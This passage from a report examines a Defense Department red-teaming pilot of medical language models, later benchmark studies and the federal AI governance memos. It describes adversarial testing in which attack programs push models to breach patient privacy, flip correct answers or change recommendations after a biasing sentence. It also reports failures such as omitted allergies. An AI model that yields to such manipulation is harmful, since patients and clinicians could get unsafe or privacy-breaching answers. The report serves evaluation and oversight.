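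In a more recent study from July 2026, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with programs instead of human testers. On 81 requests that would breach patient privacy if the model simply complied, the models failed 86% of the time, and 67% of the time even when explicitly told to obey privacy law. When the models had answered a medical exam question correctly, the attacking program could get a wrong answer to an altered version in a median of 94% of cases.

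The 94% is a rate per question, and the program had up to five rounds at each question. If a model failed 40% of single attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would fail at least once in five attempts 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92). The program also based each new attack on the model's last answer. This is a fair test of whether a determined attacker can break a model, which most patients and doctors are not trying to do.

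The study's result on bias needs similar care. Adding a sentence that invited a known error of judgment, such as deferring to a senior colleague, changed the models' recommendations in 81% of cases. Altering the patient's stated identity, such as ethnicity, income or housing, did so in 24%. The 81% figure mainly measures how easily the models can be swayed. The 24% figure is closer to what the Pentagon's spokesperson meant by demographic bias, though it too is a worst case, because the program picked whichever label seemed most likely to change the answer.

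To test for false statements, Pan and colleagues reused 131 prompts from Chang and colleagues' Stanford workshop on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had always failed. The nine commercial models failed on 63% of them and the six open models on 73%. The newer models had therefore improved on the hardest old cases, but still failed far too often to be trusted unsupervised on questions like these. The newest model with a stated date is from June 2025, about 13 months before the study appeared, and developers have since released newer models that these figures do not cover.

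The study reports more than most studies do about how reliable its judges were. Two physicians reviewed 200 of the privacy answers and disagreed on four (98% agreement). Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, defined as (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The physicians' kappa was 0.952, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 58% agreement. The program that judged privacy matched the physicians on 93% of the same answers. The program that judged false statements was right only 82% of the time, so the results on false statements are less reliable.

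### What an outsider needs

Five disclosures matter most in making findings usable. A denominator lets readers convert a count into a rate. The rubric, or written rules for judging, lets someone else apply the same standard to another model. Figures for agreement between judges show how much the result depends on who judged, and severity ratings let a hospital start with the faults that could injure someone. The model version shows whether a finding applies to a product still available or one its maker has withdrawn.

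| | Denominator | Rubric | Agreement between judges | Severity | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 1,504 answers | Published | Third reviewer for ties; no figure | Unsafe answers counted separately | Named and dated |
| Balazadeh and colleagues | None | Categories written afterwards | No figure | No scale | Named |
| Pan and colleagues | Given for each test | Published | Published | No scale | Named and dated |
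| IMDA | Flagged answers only | Published | Disputed cases counted | No scale | Named |
| Medical pilot | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

None of the published exercises fully reports every item in the table, and none reports severity well. The medical pilot is the only one that reports none of the items.

There is still a good case for the pilot. Exploratory red-teaming looks for kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, which doesn't require knowing the total number of conversations. One pair of identical X-rays is enough to show that a model can invent a surgical success. Asking 200 clinicians to log every uneventful conversation might have taken time that they could have spent finding something new. If the CDAO's staff have the 800 conversations and have sorted them well, the exercise may have served the department well without producing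 any percentages.

This defense justifies omitting a failure rate, but not omitting the kinds of failure found, which are the main result of an exercise meant to discover them. Balazadeh and colleagues described the kinds they found after two hours' work by 46 people. The department had more than four times as many participants, but the only kind it has publicly named is demographic bias.

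## The promised outputs, and AI in military medicine since

The Department of Defense promised in its release that the medical pilot would lead to benchmark datasets and help shape policy. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the CDAO was also producing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises. No public version of the datasets or the playbook had turned up by December 2026.

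The absence of the two promised outputs from public view is only weak evidence that they don't exist. The CDAO blog, whose latest listed post is from August 2025, mentions neither, but it doesn't mention the medical pilot either. The department promised to develop the datasets but never to publish them, and it may have shared both products internally.

Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, called the pilot a "yet-unpublished study". Their paper went online in November 2025, but they had presented it in May and their only source for the pilot was the January press release, so the remark describes the pilot's status in early 2025. They learned of the pilot by asking Microsoft's Copilot chatbot how the military might use language models. Copilot's suggestions for medicine included clinical note summarization and medical advisory chatbots,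 and it cited the 800 findings as a reason for caution. Copilot searches the web, so it had probably found the press release.

### What a benchmark dataset would take

A benchmark dataset is a fixed set of test questions and scoring rules that a tester can run on any model. If the finding about the sergeant whose penicillin allergy was left out of a summary became a test question, the prompt would be her twelve notes plus the exact instruction to summarize them. The expected answer would mention the allergy and the swelling in her throat, and the scoring rule would fail any summary that omitted them. A program can't apply that rule by searching for the word "penicillin", because a summary that said she tolerates penicillin would pass. A clinician or a second model has to judge the meaning, and either will make some mistakes.

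Testing for bias requires pairs of prompts and a carefully written rule for judging the answers. For the two sergeants with chest pressure, the rule should require both answers to recommend emergency care. If it required only that the man and the woman get the same advice, a model that told both of them to rest would pass. When a patient's sex should change the advice, as with sharp abdominal pain, each version of the prompt needs its own expected answer.

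Long conversations are harder to reuse. If a fault appeared only after six exchanges, the tester can script the clinician's side, but a new model may answer the second question in a way that means the third no longer makes sense.

A dataset built only from faults would also favor models that nobody had attacked. Suppose that models A and B each fail a tenth of all possible questions, that their failures are unrelated, and that each always answers a given question the same way. The testers question only A and keep the questions it failed. On that dataset A scores 0% and B scores about 90%, although the two are equally good. The same could happen when the department compares a new vendor's product with the three models from the pilot. To avoid this, the CDAO would have to add questions chosen without regard to how those models had answered. It would also need a pass mark, since the release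 mentions "performance expectations" without giving any.

Privacy is no obstacle to publishing such a dataset, because the participants used fictional cases. Federal guidance at the time, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), encouraged agencies to release the data used to evaluate a model even when they could not safely release the model. It also told them to make sure that vendors do not train their systems on the test data, which is a reason to withhold some of it. The usual compromise is to publish some sample questions and keep the rest secret, which would have been enough to show outsiders what kinds of faults the pilot found.

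### What a playbook would cover

A playbook for crowdsourced testing would have to settle the questions that caused trouble in the 2024 bounty, such as what counts as a fault, who rules on disputed reports, and how much to tell participants about the rules. A medical version would also need advice on recruiting busy clinicians, writing fictional records as untidy as real ones, and turning reports into test questions. The CDAO had wanted something like this since its July 2023 call for contractors.

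Publishing the playbook would probably fill in much of what the department left out about the pilot's method, without naming a model or revealing a prompt. An obvious place to look for it is the CDAO's undated web page *AI Assurance*, which has only the words "Coming Soon" under that heading.

### The policy promise and the rules for fielding

Influence on policy is harder to trace than a document because policies seldom list what shaped them. A rule that every note summarizer must pass a test on allergies would be a good sign of the pilot's influence. The Military Health System's Digital Policy Council, launched in March 2025, could propose such a rule. According to the system's article *Harnessing the power of AI governance for warfighter readiness*, the council has started reviewing more than 100 AI projects. Its chair, Susan Orsega, told a conference in August 2025 about an AI tool for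 cancer care that often produced unsafe or irrelevant recommendations, and she blamed poor oversight. The article doesn't mention the medical pilot, which would have given her an example from military medicine. But it is a short account of two officials' remarks, so the omission is only weak evidence that the pilot had no influence.

The department's one specific commitment was to follow the risk practices in M-24-10 if it fielded either use as "covered AI". M-24-10 is the memo Young issued on March 28, 2024, as director of the White House budget office.

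In the memo, "covered AI" includes most AI that an agency develops, uses or buys, apart from national security systems and a few other exceptions. The required practices apply only to AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's safety or rights. Young presumed that AI belongs to this group if it controls or significantly influences medical diagnosis, treatment, suicide risk assessment, or the flagging of patients for intervention.

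An advisory chatbot that tells a sergeant to rest instead of going to an emergency room would almost certainly qualify. A summarizer is less clear-cut because it doesn't recommend anything, but a doctor who reads only the summary relies on it when prescribing amoxicillin. The department's chief AI officer could also rule, after a documented risk assessment, that a particular tool fell outside the group.

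For tools inside the group, an agency had to do three things before using them:

- assess the purpose, benefits and risks in writing, and check the quality of the data;
- test the tool in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use;
- have an office that had no direct part in developing the tool review the results.

After that, the agency had to monitor the tool, train the staff who used it, and repeat the human review at least once a year. Because the memo listed medical uses as affecting rights as well as safety, it also had to find out whether the tool performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. If the agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the tool for decisions. Agencies had until December 1, 2024, to comply or stop using the AI, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver.

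The medical pilot could have supplied material for the risk assessment, but it could not have replaced the test in realistic conditions, because its cases were fictional. The pilot probably did not have to follow these practices, since the memo exempted controlled testing and evaluations of products an agency was only considering buying.

### Which memo applied

The release names M-24-10, so DefenseScoop apparently erred in citing the national security memo instead. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which carries out part of that memo, covers only AI that is a component of a national security system and leaves M-24-10 in force for everything else.

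Federal law roughly defines a national security system as one that handles classified information or serves intelligence, command of forces, weapons, or some other critical military mission. A chatbot in an ordinary military clinic is hard to fit into that definition, though one that advises medics in combat might qualify.

The difference would have mattered less than it seems, because under the framework the White House applied its safeguards to the medical uses listed in M-24-10 when they took place in the United States or affected US persons. It also added protections for AI that determines diagnoses for government personnel, which would include soldiers. Both sets of rules called for realistic testing and, where applicable, comparing performance across demographic groups.

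### The replacement of April 2025

The commitment to M-24-10 lasted longer than the memo, which the new budget director, Russell Vought, replaced with M-25-21 on April 3, 2025, three months after the release. In that memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" while keeping minimum safeguards for what he called high-impact AI. Like Young, he excluded AI that is part of a national security system.

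M-25-21 still lists medical uses of AI among those presumed to be high-impact. According to *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Winston & Strawn, these include patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment, and the medical functions of devices. Agencies must still test such AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and train its operators. A tool can count as high-impact even if a person reviews its output, so a doctor's signature does not by itself exempt the tool.

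M-25-21 drops the separate requirement in Young's memo that agencies compare a tool's performance across demographic groups. Agencies must describe any information about protected classes in the tool's data, plan for harms such as unlawful discrimination, and watch for civil rights violations. A careful agency would still compare groups to do this. The change is directly relevant to the demographic bias that the department reported from the medical pilot.

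The new memo also exempts pilot programs of limited scale and duration from the minimum practices, if the chief AI officer approves and the agency follows the practices where feasible. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to document compliance for other high-impact AI. Neither memo required the Defense Department to list its individual AI uses in a public inventory, so outsiders cannot easily see how the department classified a given medical tool.

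### Changes at the CDAO

The office that sponsored the pilot also changed in 2025. According to the CDAO's *Organization*, a web page with a short history, the office moved under the under secretary for research and engineering and launched GenAI.mil, which gives the department's military, civilian and contract employees access to generative AI. By some point in 2026, the service had a million users, who had entered nearly 40 million prompts, or about 40 each. The department certified the tools as safe for controlled unclassified information, but that certification concerns data protection and does not show that the answers are medically sound.

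A 2026 strategy memo set the goal of making the department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, an "AI-first" force. A program manager at the Defense Health Agency summed up its approach as rapid deployment, data sharing and "speed wins". The CDAO now lists speed, focus and trust as its approach, and under "trust" it promises secure and responsible systems.

The status of the Responsible AI division in 2026 is unclear. The CDAO's page on its organization doesn't mention the division, but it doesn't list other divisions either. Matthew Johnson still presented himself as its chief in 2025. His slides from that year, *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, still included crowdsourcing after the medical pilot as one of three approaches to assurance, along with automation and drawing on several disciplines. The difficulties he listed included a shortage of people trained in assurance and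 immature testing methods.

### The argument over benchmarks

In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, urges the CDAO to start a formal benchmarking initiative and go beyond pilot programs led by vendors. It recommends a repository of benchmarks, standard safety thresholds for purchases, benchmarking throughout a model's life, and red-teaming before deployment. It also refers to expanding existing efforts, so its complaint is that the department's benchmarking is patchy.

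The department's account of its assurance work is mostly about guidance. The CDAO published frameworks for testing and evaluation in May 2024 and a toolkit for generative AI on December 11, 2024, three weeks before it announced the results of the medical pilot. The pilot may have influenced the toolkit, since the testing took place that fall, but the CDAO didn't mention the pilot in its short announcement of the toolkit. In his slides, Johnson described the office's broader Responsible AI toolkit as a set of assessment questions, sorted by a person's role and the stage of the project, with links to tools for addressing the risks they identify. A companion portal lets teams share tools and documents. Johnson also listed red-teaming of the most advanced models among the division's tasks.

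Such a toolkit helps a team think through what could go wrong, and it suits a department that uses AI for everything from logistics to surgery. But two teams could answer every question carefully and still test their products in different ways. If one vendor reports that doctors liked its summaries and another reports the share of medications it listed correctly, a hospital can't tell which product is safer. To compare them, it would have to give both products the same records and score them by the same rule. The federation has the better argument on this point, and the datasets promised in January 2025 would have directly addressed it. The department may already use those datasets internally. If so, publishing even a description of the questions and the scoring would help its case.

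### An AI note-taker reaches the hospitals

While the datasets remained unpublished, military hospitals began using AI for clinical notes. From October 31 to December 11, 2025, the Defense Health Agency ran a limited release of a tool called Clinical AI Agent for about 400 providers at four sites: Madigan Army Medical Center, the naval medical centers at Camp Lejeune and Portsmouth, and Wilford Hall Ambulatory Surgical Center. In 2026 the agency extended the technology in phases to military hospitals and clinics worldwide.

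The provider asks for the patient's verbal consent, then starts a recording. The two talk as usual, and the provider can pause the recording or add to it later, such as when laboratory results arrive. The software drafts a note from the conversation. The provider must review and sign the note before it becomes a permanent part of the patient's electronic record, which follows a service member to the Department of Veterans Affairs.

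The note-taking tool does a different task from the summarizer in the medical pilot. It drafts a new note from a conversation the doctor has just had, while a summarizer condenses old notes the doctor may never have read. If the sergeant mentions her penicillin allergy during the visit and the draft leaves it out, the doctor has a fair chance of noticing, having heard about it a few minutes earlier. A doctor reading a summary of twelve old notes has no such memory to check it against.

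The two tasks are connected, though. If the doctor signs the faulty draft, the omission enters the record, and even a perfect summarizer could not recover the allergy from that note. Drafting can also introduce errors that summarizing written notes can't, such as mishearing the name of a drug.

The agency's published evidence is favorable but thin. Providers reported spending significantly less time on notes, but the agency gave no figure. They also described better conversations with patients, and patients liked having a doctor who wasn't looking at a screen. These are real benefits, especially if, as one of the agency's doctors said, paperwork is among the main causes of burnout. The agency did not report how often the drafts contained errors, how serious the errors were, or how many the providers caught.

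User feedback can't supply those figures, because doctors can't report errors they miss. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the 400 providers used the tool for ten visits a day on 28 working days, producing 112,000 notes. If one draft in 200 had a serious error and the providers caught nine in ten of those errors, they would have signed 56 faulty notes. Most providers would not have signed any, and their feedback could be excellent. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of signed notes with the recordings. The agency may have done this without publishing the results.

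The agency does not mention the medical pilot in its account, so there is no published link between the pilot's findings and the tool. It also doesn't explain how it classified the tool under M-25-21. Six weeks of use at four sites would fit the memo's exemption for limited pilots, but a worldwide rollout would not. The agency could argue that a draft note is not a principal basis for diagnosis or treatment, although the next doctor to see the patient may well rely on it.

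Neither the agency's account nor the Military Health System's article on governance reports a medical advisory chatbot in use. The closest either comes is a remark by Stephen Ferrara, then the acting head of health affairs, that the system was investing in AI-powered support for post-traumatic stress, suicide risk and brain injury. That support could be a chatbot or a program that scans records for warning signs. The CDAO's page does not specify whether GenAI.mil answers medical questions, but general-purpose chatbots usually do, so service members may already have an official chatbot they can ask about symptoms.
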